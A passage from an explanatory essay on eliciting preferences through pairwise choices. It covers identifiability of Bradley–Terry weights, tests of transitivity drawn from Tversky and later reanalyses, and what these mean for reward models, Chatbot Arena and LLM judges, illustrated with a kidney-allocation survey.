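Asking in two steps would keep most of the information. Respondents first choose patient A, patient B or "I cannot decide". Those who can't decide are then asked why, and which patient they would pick if they had to. The reasons offered should be specific, since "flip a coin" could express indifference, conflict or a belief in lotteries. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asks language models to choose between patients, and one version includes a third option that gives a specific reason: "Both patients deserve the kidney". The hospital could use the final answers to estimate leanings, and the earlier ones to identify pairs of patients that a score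 alone shouldn't decide between.

The extra steps take time, and people may learn to avoid them by always choosing a patient at once. A designer can check for this by randomly assigning some respondents to an ordinary forced choice and comparing how often each group picks each patient. The same design would work for raters who compare two replies from a chatbot. A rater may have no preference because both replies are fine or because both are harmful, and a trainer who receives only a forced choice cannot tell which.

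## What the fitted weights do and do not identify

Even if everyone in the kidney survey traded attributes off at steady rates, could always decide, and answered as many questions as the analyst liked, their answers would not fully determine the weights. The analyst would have to settle the rest by assumption. Those assumptions have fairly little effect on the exchange rates between attributes, but they greatly affect the sizes of the weights and any claim about how strongly people feel.

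### The missing zero

Since only the differences between scores affect the predictions, an analyst has to pick a zero. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, for example, makes all the scores sum to zero. The choice of zero is harmless if the comparisons connect all the options. For a fixed list of options, *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, gives the condition as a chain from any option to any other in which each option has beaten the next at least once. If no comparison links two sets of options, each set has its own arbitrary zero. If one set has won every comparison with the other, the gap between their scores has no upper limit.

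Reward models can easily end up with several arbitrary zeros, because raters usually compare replies to the same prompt. A trainer could add five points to the score of every reply to a medical question, and nothing to the scores of replies to a request for a poem, without changing any predicted choice between replies to the same prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 2 for some medical advice therefore doesn't mean that the poem is the better reply. A reward model carries over what it learns from one prompt to similar ones, which may help make scores comparable across prompts. But as *ResponseRank* notes, scores are only comparable between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

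### Strong preferences or steady answers

If we double all three weights in the kidney example, A scores 3.8 and B scores 4.2. A year of waiting is still worth two life years and a dependent is still worth three, but the chance of choosing A falls from 45% to about 40%. With ten times the original weights, it falls to 12%, though B ranks above A in every case.

A respondent with doubled weights might care twice as much about everything. Or she might care exactly as much as before and make fewer slips. To see why the choices can't distinguish these, write *β* for how much she cares about each attribute and *λ* for how consistently she answers:

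$$\text{log-odds of A over B} = \lambda \, (\beta_1 \Delta_1 + \beta_2 \Delta_2 + \beta_3 \Delta_3)$$

Each Δ is the difference between the two patients on one attribute. Only the products *λβ* affect the choices, so a fitted weight of 0.20 could be 1 × 0.20 or 2 × 0.10. *Discrete choice models* (Davis, Burton and Kragt, 2016) explains that analysts conventionally set *λ* to 1 and report the products as if they were preferences.

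For example, in a British survey, Bansback, Hole and colleagues asked 1,799 people to make 15 choices each between two lives, with each life described by an EQ-5D-5L health state and a length of one, five or ten years (*Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, 2014). They rotated the questions so that the same ones came early for some people and late for others, then fitted separate weights to each third of the survey.

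| | Questions 1–5 | Questions 6–10 | Questions 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of life in full health | 0.431 | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| A year of extreme pain or discomfort | −0.216 | −0.191 | −0.188 |
| Second weight divided by the first | −0.50 | −0.51 | −0.49 |

The raw weights on staying alive and avoiding pain both fell over ten questions, much more likely because people got tired than because they cared less about either. The ratio between the weights hardly changed, and extreme pain reduced the value of a year of life by about half throughout.

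Fatigue doesn't fully explain how the weights changed during the survey. Severe anxiety or depression removed 0.48 of a year's value in the first third and 0.39 in the last, and a test narrowly rejected the hypothesis that only consistency had changed. The practical difference was small, since the values of all 3,125 health states from the first and last thirds correlated at 0.985. People also don't always become less consistent as they go. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* (Karim, Craig and Groothuis-Oudshoorn, 2022) found that answers in a Dutch survey became more consistent until about the fourteenth task and less consistent after that.

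#### Comparing groups

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere explained in 1993 that larger raw weights in one group may only mean that its members answer more consistently. Dividing one weight by another from the same group cancels *λ*, so analysts can compare these exchange rates across groups. They can also fit a common set of weights with a scaling factor for each group, as Mulhern and colleagues did with their three arms. Wright, Vass and colleagues (2018) warn in *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments* that differences in consistency may explain much of the apparent variation between groups in health surveys.

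Ratios of weights magnify uncertainty in the denominator. If a year of waiting has a weight of 0.20 and a life year could have any weight from 0.05 to 0.15, a year of waiting could be worth from 1.3 to 4 life years. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a systematic review, found studies that reported such ratios with no margin of error, presumably because both weights were statistically significant.

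Scaling factors can mislead too. If one group answers at random, all its true weights are zero, and a scaling factor near zero will make any other group's weights fit its answers. Davis and colleagues simulated this 5,000 times, with one group that made trade-offs and another that chose at random. They warn that an analyst could conclude that the two groups have the same preferences. They advise publishing the scaling factor along with each group's rescaled weights, which would at least let a reader notice that one group's weights were close to zero.

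### Where strength of preference comes from

Imagine a respondent who never makes a mistake. Count a life year as 1 and let *w* be the value of a year of waiting. He picks three extra life years over one extra year of waiting, then two years of waiting over three life years, then five life years over two years of waiting:

$$w < 3, \qquad 2w > 3, \qquad 2w < 5$$

So *w* is between 1.5 and 2.5, and more pairs would narrow the range. His choice of B over A also sets a lower bound on the value of a dependent, *d*. B's three extra years of waiting and one dependent must outweigh A's seven extra life years, so *d* > 7 − 3*w*. If *w* is 1.5, a dependent is worth more than 2.5 life years, but if *w* is 2.5, the bound is −0.5, which adds nothing to our assumption that *d* is positive.

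However many choices a person makes between patients, they reveal only how he ranks the patients. If we assume he scores each patient by a weighted sum of features, we can work out from enough of that ranking how much of one feature he would trade for another, but not how strongly he cares overall. Without that assumption, we can infer even less. For example, if someone ranks three chatbot replies without error, scores of 1, 2 and 3 fit the ranking as well as scores of 1, 2 and 300.

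Oddly, unlimited comparisons determine a reward function more closely when people make Bradley–Terry errors than when they choose perfectly, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Under this model, someone who chooses B over A 99% of the time must see a larger gap in value between them than someone who chooses B 55% of the time. But this works only because the analyst has assumed how the error rate depends on the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the gap.

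The assumed shape of the error distribution matters most for lopsided choices. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) describes two common options, logistic errors (which give the Bradley–Terry model) and normal errors (which give the Thurstone model). The table adds the Cauchy distribution, in which very large errors are fairly common, and shows how many times larger the score gap is for the more lopsided of two choices.

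| Assumed errors | 99% split compared with 60% split | 60% split compared with 55% split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 11 | 2.0 |
| Normal | 9 | 2.0 |
| Cauchy | 98 | 2.1 |

The right-hand column shows why exchange rates are safer to rely on than strengths. The choice of curve hardly matters near an even split, and at an even split any symmetric curve gives the two options equal scores. The finding that a year of waiting is worth two life years came from an even split, so it doesn't depend on the errors being logistic.

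#### When the majority prefers the worse option

If the errors are not symmetric, even the direction of a preference is uncertain. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that choices reveal nothing about preferences without some assumption about errors. Suppose a respondent values A one point more than B on 80% of days, and B six points more than A on the other 20%. She chooses A four times out of five, but on average she values B 0.4 points more. The same arithmetic applies to a population in which 80% slightly prefer A and 20% strongly prefer B.

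Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times, because people tend to decide faster when the gap is larger. If the choices of B came from rare but very strong feelings, they should be quick. The researchers prove that a majority for A can be trusted if, for every response time, at least as many choices of A as of B were made within that time. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the errors, only that larger gaps bring faster answers. That assumption may not hold in a moral survey, where a respondent who uses a shortcut also answers quickly.

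#### The spelling mistake and the dangerous advice

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply the problem to chatbots. Nearly everyone would prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as equally large because people choose the better reply almost 100% of the time in both cases. Most training sets don't even provide those percentages, since they contain each pair of replies only once.

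Forced choices don't record how strong each preference is, and this matters when a developer has to choose between models. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model is better on two prompts by 0.2 points each, and the other is better on a third by 100 points because it corrects a medical error. The first model wins two prompts out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only the direction of each preference can always find the best available model.

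They suggest asking raters how much they would pay for the better reply. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and the question added roughly 6–10% to the time per pair. Reassuringly, raters gave high amounts when one reply was just an error message and low amounts when both replies were adequate. A model trained on these amounts also predicted other amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. This shows the amounts aren't pure noise, but a model trained on amounts should be better at predicting them. The raters also never had to pay what they said they would.

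Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict Bradley–Terry, because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the distribution reflects both the errors around the true gap for each pair of replies and the variation in that gap between pairs. Bradley–Terry assumes that the errors are logistic but makes no assumption about how the gaps vary.

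### What a weighted sum leaves out

A weighted sum gives the twentieth life year the same weight as the first, and the second dependent the same weight as the first. It also gives dependents the same weight whether the patient will live for two more years or thirty. People may disagree with all of this, and designers can check whether they do.

To test for diminishing value, a designer can repeat the same trade-off at different points on the scale. In one pair, one patient would gain two life years and the other four, but the first has waited a year longer. In another pair, the gains are 20 and 22 years, with the same difference in waiting time. A weighted sum predicts the same split for both pairs. If 55% choose the larger gain in the first pair and 45% in the second, extra years lose value as they accumulate. It matters that the split crosses 50%, because a drop from 55% to 51% could simply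 mean that people answered the second pair less consistently.

Because of that ambiguity, any test of the score is also partly a test of the assumed errors, which has caused trouble in research on choices under risk. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study by David Buschena and David Zilberman in which unconventional theories of choice fit the data better than the standard theory if errors were assumed to be equally large for every question, but no better if their size could vary.

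An analyst can find thresholds by fitting a separate weight for each level instead of a straight line. When Bansback and colleagues did this for health, the weight of a year fell by 0.037 from slight to moderate pain, 0.091 from moderate to severe, and 0.042 from severe to extreme. A straight line would have hidden how much worse people think pain becomes once it is severe.

Interactions need an extra term. To let the value of a dependent vary with the patient's prospects, the analyst adds the product of the two attributes:

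$$s(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3 + w_4 x_1 x_3$$

Here *x*₁ is life years and *x*₃ is dependents. If *w*₄ is negative, dependents count for less when the patient has more life to gain. The analyst can check whether the extra term improves the fit by more than chance would, preferably on answers that weren't used to fit the model.

Testing every interaction this way is impractical. With six attributes at four levels each, a model needs 18 weights for the separate levels and another 135 for all the interactions between two attributes. A survey needs at least as many different pairs as the model has weights. The survey by Bansback and colleagues had 120 pairs, too few to estimate the 160 possible interactions between two areas of health. They included interactions between health and length of life, but assumed that ten years with a problem are exactly ten times as bad as one. According to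 earlier studies they cite, this holds for averages but not for individuals. They could have tested the assumption because their survey used three lengths of life, but they left that for later.

So a designer has to guess which interactions matter and include pairs that could reveal them. The interviews about kidney patients are a good source of guesses. If several people say that dependents matter only when the patient has few years to live, the survey should test that.

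### One average, several groups or a weight for each person

An analyst can fit one set of weights to everybody, one to each of a few groups, or one to each person. The more the weights can differ, the more answers the analyst needs. Suppose the analyst knows every weight except the one on waiting, which is really 0.20, and asks only perfectly balanced questions in which the patients' waits differ by five years. Fifteen answers from one person would leave a 95% range of roughly 0 to 0.40. If 100 people shared the same weights, their 1,500 answers would narrow it to between 0.18 and 0.22.

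The average is precise, but it may describe nobody. In one pair, Bansback and colleagues offered five years in a poor state of health or one year in a different poor state. The average values of the two states were −0.08 and −0.22 per year, where a negative value means worse than being dead. Five years in the first state come to −0.40, so the single year, at −0.22, scores higher in the model. Yet two-thirds of respondents chose the five years. The researchers attribute this to disagreement about whether the first state was slightly better or slightly worse than death, since people who thought it was better would want more years in it.

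Averaging the weights also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently. Suppose half the respondents have weights of 0.10 on both a life year and a year of waiting, and the other half have 0.05 and 0.20. The first half count a year of waiting as much as 1 life year, and the second half count it as much as 4. The average weights give a rate of 2. If the first half now answer twice as consistently, their weights double and the average rate falls to 1.6, though nobody's own rate has changed. Zilberstein and colleagues avoided this in the heart-transplant study by rescaling each person's weights to sum to 1 before averaging.

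Latent class models infer groups from people's answers, with no one assigned to a group in advance. Karim and colleagues fitted a version that separates groups with different priorities from groups that differ only in consistency. Although 380 people each completed 24 paired comparisons and 25 tasks of another kind, they allowed only two groups of each sort. One of the groups, mostly young men, seemed to ignore every health attribute. *Patient preferences in the treatment of hemophilia A* used a latent class model on 57 people and acknowledges that this was too few, since most such studies have more than 300.

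An analyst can also let every person's weights differ and use the whole sample to stabilize the individual estimates. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument that much of the apparent variation is only a difference in how consistently people choose, which scales all of a person's weights up or down together. Its model lets people differ both in consistency and in the relative sizes of their weights, but *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2009) found that accurate estimates take more respondents, and more choices from each, than commercial market research typically collects. Davis and colleagues cite a warning that even with that much data, the two kinds of variation may be impossible to tell apart.

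The choice of questions matters a lot for estimating one person's weights without relying on anyone else's. In simulations with six outcomes, Zilberstein and colleagues needed up to about 50 questions when they based each one on the earlier answers, while 250 questions with randomly chosen pairs were not enough.

### Choosing informative pairs

Random pairs do badly because most of them are too easy. If one patient is far ahead, nearly everyone chooses that patient, and they would do so under a wide range of weights. In a Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer gives about a weight is

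$$p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

where *p* is the chance of choosing A and Δ is the difference between the patients on that attribute. At an even split, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. At 99% it is about 0.01, so the analyst needs 25 times as many answers to learn as much.

A near-tie between two similar patients is not much use either, because Δ is small. In the best pairs, large differences offset each other. Suppose a year of waiting is worth 2.1 life years rather than 2. In a choice between one year of waiting and two life years, that raises the share who choose the longer wait from 50% to 50.25%, which no ordinary survey could detect. In a choice between ten years of waiting and twenty life years, it raises the share to 52.5%.

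People answer near-ties least reliably. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that errors increase as options get closer, and call this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. Bansback and colleagues found that the majority disagreed with their fitted values on 12 of the 120 pairs, all with very small differences in QALYs. Such errors are tolerable in a large survey, because the analyst uses the split between many people rather than any single answer. They are more serious when a program adapts to one person, because one wrong answer to a near-tie can rule out that person's true weights. When Zilberstein and colleagues added errors to their simulations, the method with nearly the best theoretical speed lost the most accuracy, and the one they adopted had 30% less error.

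A designer also needs the weights to know which pairs are nearly tied, but the survey is meant to estimate those weights. Bansback and colleagues had a computer choose pairs that would make the estimates as precise as possible if all the weights were zero. This common starting point assumes that people are equally likely to choose either option in every pair, including pairs that turn out to be lopsided. A small pilot survey would give the designer better initial guesses of the weights.

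Other aims can conflict with precision. Only 18 of the 120 British pairs offered lives of different lengths, so the weight on a year of life was relatively uncertain, and every health value in the study has that weight as its denominator. Karim and colleagues compared every state of health with the same fixed state. This made the task easier for respondents but reduced the design's efficiency to around 40–50%, so they would have needed at least twice as many answers for the same precision.

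Even a well-designed survey covers almost none of the possible pairs. With 3,125 states of health and three lengths of life, Bansback and colleagues could have asked about 43.9 million different pairs, and they used one in every 366,000. Between 145 and 309 people answered each pair used. Predictions for all the other pairs come from the weighted sum and the assumed errors.

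## Testing whether choices are transitive

A Bradley–Terry fit gives each option a score and uses the scores to fill in the unasked pairs. The scores rank the options, sometimes with ties, whatever people chose, so the fit can't show that their choices are transitive. To test that, an analyst has to look at the choices themselves.

This is difficult because people waver. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and then C over A may only have slipped once. Researchers therefore state transitivity as a condition on how often people make each choice, and they use several versions. Weak stochastic transitivity says that if at least half of choices favour *a* over *b*, and at least half favour *b* over *c*, then at least half must favour *a* over *c*. Strong stochastic transitivity says that the share for *a* over *c* must also be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares. The triangle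 inequality is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) + P(b \text{ over } c) - P(a \text{ over } c) \leq 1$$

The formula follows if every answer comes from a transitive ranking. Anyone who ranks *c* above *a* must rank *b* above *a* or *c* above *b*. So the share who rank *c* above *a* can't be larger than the share who rank *b* above *a* plus the share who rank *c* above *b*, and rearranging this gives the formula.

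The table shows how large the share choosing *a* over *c* must be under each condition.

| | If 60% choose *a* over *b* and 60% *b* over *c* | If both shares are 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | at least 20% | at least 80% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 60% | at least 90% |
| Bradley–Terry | exactly 69% | exactly 99% |

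Bradley–Terry implies all three conditions and demands more than any of them, so choices can contradict its predictions without being intransitive.

### A cycle among people who don't cycle

Suppose a third of the respondents to a kidney survey choose by life years alone, a third by waiting time and a third by dependents.

| | Life years gained | Years waiting | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 15 | 2 | 1 |
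| Patient B | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Patient C | 5 | 4 | 2 |

If three equal groups of respondents rank patients A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds of respondents choose A over B, two-thirds choose B over C, and two-thirds choose C over A. The majorities form a cycle although every respondent has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

Weak stochastic transitivity fails here because two-thirds of respondents choose A over B and two-thirds choose B over C, but only a third choose A over C. The triangle inequality holds, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the most it permits. It therefore correctly allows that each respondent may be transitive. If each pair gets the same number of answers, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three patients the same score, as it did for the earlier 60% cycle.

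If some pairs are compared more often than others, the model may produce a ranking that comes from the survey's design. Suppose the survey asked only about A against B and B against C. The best-fitting scores would put A 0.69 points above B and B 0.69 above C, and predict that 80% would choose A over C, when in fact a third would. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about reward models, whose scores for a cycle depend on which comparisons are in the training data.

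In *CurmElo*, Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis describe ranking software that looks for hidden disagreement of this kind. An option that everybody finds average should win less often as its opponents get stronger. If an option's win rate jumps around instead, some raters probably love it and others hate it.

One person's choices can form a cycle over time even if her preferences are transitive on any given day. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who chooses between two of three possible places to meet her student, always picking the one nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. On any given day she could rank all three places by distance, but over a term she chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each two-thirds of the time.

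### Tversky's gambles

People's choices can also form a cycle because of the rule they use. Suppose a respondent chooses the patient who would gain more life years, unless the difference is two years or less, in which case she chooses the one who has waited longer. Patient D would gain 10 life years and has waited six years, E would gain 12 and has waited four, and F would gain 14 and has waited two. She chooses D over E and E over F because of the waiting times, but F over D because F would gain four more life years. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

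In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to provoke intransitive choices. They ran from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Tversky showed participants each chance as a slice of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. He expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours and the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles.

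Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who seemed to choose this way. These eight then judged each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. The first student took the bigger prize 75% to 85% of the time when the two options were neighbours, but only 15% of the time when they were the two furthest apart. Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight.

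A second experiment used fictional college applicants, and 15 of 36 students passed the screening. About 31% of the triples in their answers formed cycles, compared with the 20% expected under weak stochastic transitivity. None of the students had noticed the cycles. One student called the rule "a reasonable way to make choices" after hearing it explained.

Because of the screening, these experiments can't show how common cycles are. Tversky stated that his aim was to see whether reliable cycles could be produced at all.

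### The reanalysis and its critics

Regenwetter and colleagues questioned even this. Tversky had tested weak stochastic transitivity, which a person can violate by moving between several transitive rankings, as the professor does. His statistics were also wrong. Iverson and Falmagne had shown in 1985 that only one of Tversky's violations was significant under the correct test. Even so, Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that cited the experiment as proof that people violate transitivity or rational choice more generally.

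They tested the triangle inequality instead. With up to five options and no ties allowed, the inequality holds exactly when some mixture of transitive rankings could produce the observed probabilities.

| Data | Number tested | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's eight screened students | 8 | 1 |
| Earlier studies, with answers pooled across people | 107 | 4 |
| New experiment on 18 unscreened students, with three sets of gambles each | 54 | 2, both from one student |

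At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about this many violations in the two larger rows. The new experiment again repeated each pair 20 times. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly generated violations, so it wasn't too weak to find any.

Passing the triangle inequality doesn't prove that anyone is transitive, though. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, shows that the inequality can hold even when every set of answers is a cycle. Suppose a woman judges the three kidney patients in many separate rounds. In two-thirds of the rounds she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the rest she reverses all three choices. Overall, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time and A over C one-third of the time. These totals are the same as for the three groups of respondents who never cycled, so only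 her answers within each round can show that she cycles.

Birnbaum also questions the assumption that a person's repeated answers are independent. For 15 of the 18 students in the new experiment, answers were more alike in rounds close together in time than in rounds far apart. One student passed the triangle test but may still have had intransitive preferences. Among four gambles, this student chose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the fourth 80% to 90% of the time, but chose the fourth over the first 80% of the time. The full cycle appeared in 12 of 20 rounds. Birnbaum acknowledges that this could be chance, since several sets of four gambles could have shown a cycle.

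Despite these objections, Birnbaum agrees that there is little evidence for the kind of intransitivity Tversky reported. In an earlier experiment, Birnbaum and Gutierrez asked 327 people about similar gambles twice. After allowing for slips, they estimated that about 1% of these people were truly intransitive on one set of three gambles.

Other researchers are less willing to dismiss cycles. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in ways their model predicted. This doesn't fully answer Regenwetter and colleagues, because a person who switches between transitive rankings can produce the same violations.

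Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to cause a cycle in people's choices and found that the cycle could be the most common pattern. Such lotteries exist because "usually pays more" isn't transitive. For example, suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. A beats B in five of the nine possible outcomes, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. Someone who always takes the likelier winner will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

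Most people seem to be transitive about ordinary gambles, but well-chosen options can make many of them choose in cycles. A survey designer could create such options by accident, for instance by varying life years in steps so small that respondents ignore them.

### Moral and health choices

Choosing between gambles is very different from deciding who should get a kidney. For moral choices, the closest human evidence comes from a study led by Michel Regenwetter, in which people judged which of two wrongs was worse. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that their judgements were transitive, and that most participants ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. That is reassuring about broad kinds of wrongdoing, but it doesn't show how people weigh several attributes of one patient against several attributes of another, where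 they may use rules like the lexicographic semiorder. Flanigan and Si's work also gives a reason to expect cycles in allocation surveys from people who care about the overall pattern of decisions.

Wasson and colleagues gave the same sort of task to five language models and found that averaging answers can hide violations of transitivity, a problem that also matters for human surveys. Each model judged 12 sets of wrongs without first reasoning step by step. The models' choices fitted a single order in the weak sense in 36 of the 60 sets, and a mixture of orders in only 13. Presenting the same pairs the other way round changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests and had almost the same ranking. Gemini's averaged answers passed even though its choices fitted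 a mixture of orders in none of the separate sets.

Averaging can make choices look transitive when they aren't, because it pulls shares towards 50%, where the triangle inequality is easy to satisfy. Three even splits give 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, well below the limit of 1. Pooling a health survey's answers before checking for cycles could create the same false appearance of order.

Most health surveys can't properly test whether choices are transitive. A time trade-off gives each state of health a number, so the answers can't form a cycle even if the person's choices between states would. A discrete choice experiment could reveal cycles, but only if the same person compares each of three options with the other two. A design that picks pairs only to estimate weights precisely, like that of Bansback and colleagues, need not include all three comparisons, let alone repeat them.

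### A design that can detect cycles

A better design is built from linked triples of choices: A against B, B against C and A against C. One round isn't enough, because a person who answers at random avoids a cycle three times out of four. A person who truly ranks the patients A, B, C but slips on 10% of answers still produces a cycle in 9% of rounds.

Asking the same questions again separates cycles caused by slips from real ones. If slips are independent, the person with the ranking ABC has less than a 1% chance of producing the same cycle in both rounds, while someone who truly cycles and slips equally often has a 53% chance. The designer should put other questions between the two rounds, because people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them to look consistent. Both rounds should be in the same sitting, since answers can change between sittings for other reasons.

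Showing that a particular person is transitive takes far more questions. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to find violations isn't evidence that there are none. Toyoda's test therefore uses a failure of weak stochastic transitivity as the null hypothesis, and a person passes only if the data reject it. With 20 repeats of each pair, someone who chose the higher-ranked option 15 times in every pair would pass at the 5% level, but 14 times wouldn't be enough. Testing a single triple this way takes 60 questions, so an ordinary survey can estimate how common cycles are but can't show that a particular person is transitive.

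#### Adding dominance pairs

A few dominance tests help show whether people are paying attention. In the kidney survey, such a test might pair two patients who are identical except that one would gain more life years and has waited longer. The English study that valued the EQ-5D-5L had no such pairs.

We can't infer why people fail from the failure rate alone. If 10% of people choose the worse option, everyone may make mistakes a tenth of the time, or a fifth of respondents may be clicking at random while the rest never make mistakes. Showing the same people the pair again distinguishes these explanations.

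| | Fail once | Change their answer | Fail both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone slips 10% of the time | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| A fifth answer at random | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Birnbaum uses the first case to warn against treating 10% of failures as proof that some people truly prefer the worse option. Failure rates from different discrete choice experiments are also hard to compare, because the designer decides how obvious the better option is. A patient who is better on six attributes is easier to spot than one who has waited a month longer. Some respondents also fail deliberately, like the woman who rejected the best possible state of well-being as "too perfect".

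Someone who passes all these tests was probably paying attention and has a fairly consistent order of preference. The tests can't show that the order is a good one, or that the fitted weights describe it. A person passes whether they give a life year three times the weight of a dependent, do the reverse, or always give the kidney to the patient of their own race.

### Training an AI on preferences that may cycle

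Some methods of training AI drop the assumption that each reply has a single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model, which represents each reply by several numbers. In the simplest version there are two, *x* and *y*:

$$\text{log-odds of } a \text{ over } b = x_a y_b - y_a x_b$$

If three replies lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, this formula predicts that people will choose each one over the next 70% of the time. A model that gives each reply a single score cannot produce such a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) combines an ordinary score with a cyclic part, so that one reply can beat three others that form a cycle among themselves.

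A developer must then decide what the AI should do when no reply is best. Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game between two AIs, each trying to give the reply that people prefer. It looks for a strategy that no other strategy beats more than half the time. In the two-thirds cycle, that means giving each reply a third of the time. If one reply beats every other by a majority, the strategy is to always give that reply. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that whenever no such winner exists, the majorities contain a cycle, though even when there is a winner, there can be cycles among the losing replies.

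Giving each of the three replies a third of the time may be a reasonable compromise for a chatbot. In a hospital, the same policy would amount to a lottery among the three patients, which the public might or might not accept.

Other developers keep Bradley–Terry and clean the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that finds cycles in the labels and corrects them or gives them less weight when they contradict a trusted reward model. This makes sense if the cycles are labeling mistakes, but if they come from groups with different priorities, as in the kidney example, the cleaning removes real disagreement and makes the ranking look more settled than people's views are.

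#### Do real comparisons contain cycles?

The experiments behind the new methods don't show whether raters produce cycles, because they used constructed ones. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* took replies that had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then compared one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness until a cycle appeared. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also constructed its cycles. These tests show only that the models can learn a cycle. In March 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* noted that there was no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

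The best evidence from real votes suggests that cycles aren't the main problem. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous AI models. Statistical models that allow cycles improved predictions of new votes by at most about 0.02% overall, and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of AIs that had not been compared in the training data.

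Bradley–Terry's exact predictions still failed for votes between two versions of the same AI, even though those votes formed no cycles. The votes were 1.37 times as decisive, in log-odds, as the versions' scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other AIs implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues explain that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so a small advantage stands out. This may also explain the choices between the kidney patients who differed by one drink a week.

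The Arena result describes whole AIs, averaged over many prompts and voters, so cycles among three replies to one prompt could cancel out. To look for these cycles, a developer would need the same rater to compare each pair of the three replies, preferably twice.

Developers also use language models as judges in place of human raters. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that these judges do produce cycles when they compare replies in pairs, and produce more when they reason step by step first, even though the reasoning makes their verdicts more accurate. Some cycles may come from the order in which the replies appear, since *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles correlate strongly with how much a judge's verdict depends on that order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests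 instead that a language model, like the professor, moves between several consistent rankings. Developers can test for the first cause by showing each pair in both orders. To test for the second, they need repeated verdicts on the same triples, so that they can recover the separate rankings before averaging the verdicts.

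## Asking again: stability over time

The test for cycles repeats its questions within one sitting so that people's views have no time to change. To find out whether their views do change, a researcher has to ask the same people again days or weeks later. This matters to a hospital because it would run its kidney survey once and then apply the weights for years.

### How to measure stability

The easiest check is to repeat a few questions within a single survey, with the patients swapped left to right so that respondents are less likely to recognise the questions. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* describes experiments that asked people the same questions about their life values again within minutes. Such values normally take years to change, so any difference between the answers probably comes from the method of asking.

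Repeating the questions in a later session tests whether answers also change over time. If people change 15% of their answers within a session and 15% across two weeks, the two weeks made no difference. A researcher can also fit separate weights to each session and compare them. This uses every answer instead of only the repeated ones, but the weights would differ a little even for someone whose values stayed the same, because each set is estimated from a limited number of answers.

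Researchers report changed answers in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a question 80% of the time. If we ask her twice, the chance of two usual answers is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the chance of two unusual ones is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. She therefore agrees with herself 68% of the time and disagrees 32% of the time. In general, if *p* is the share of usual answers,

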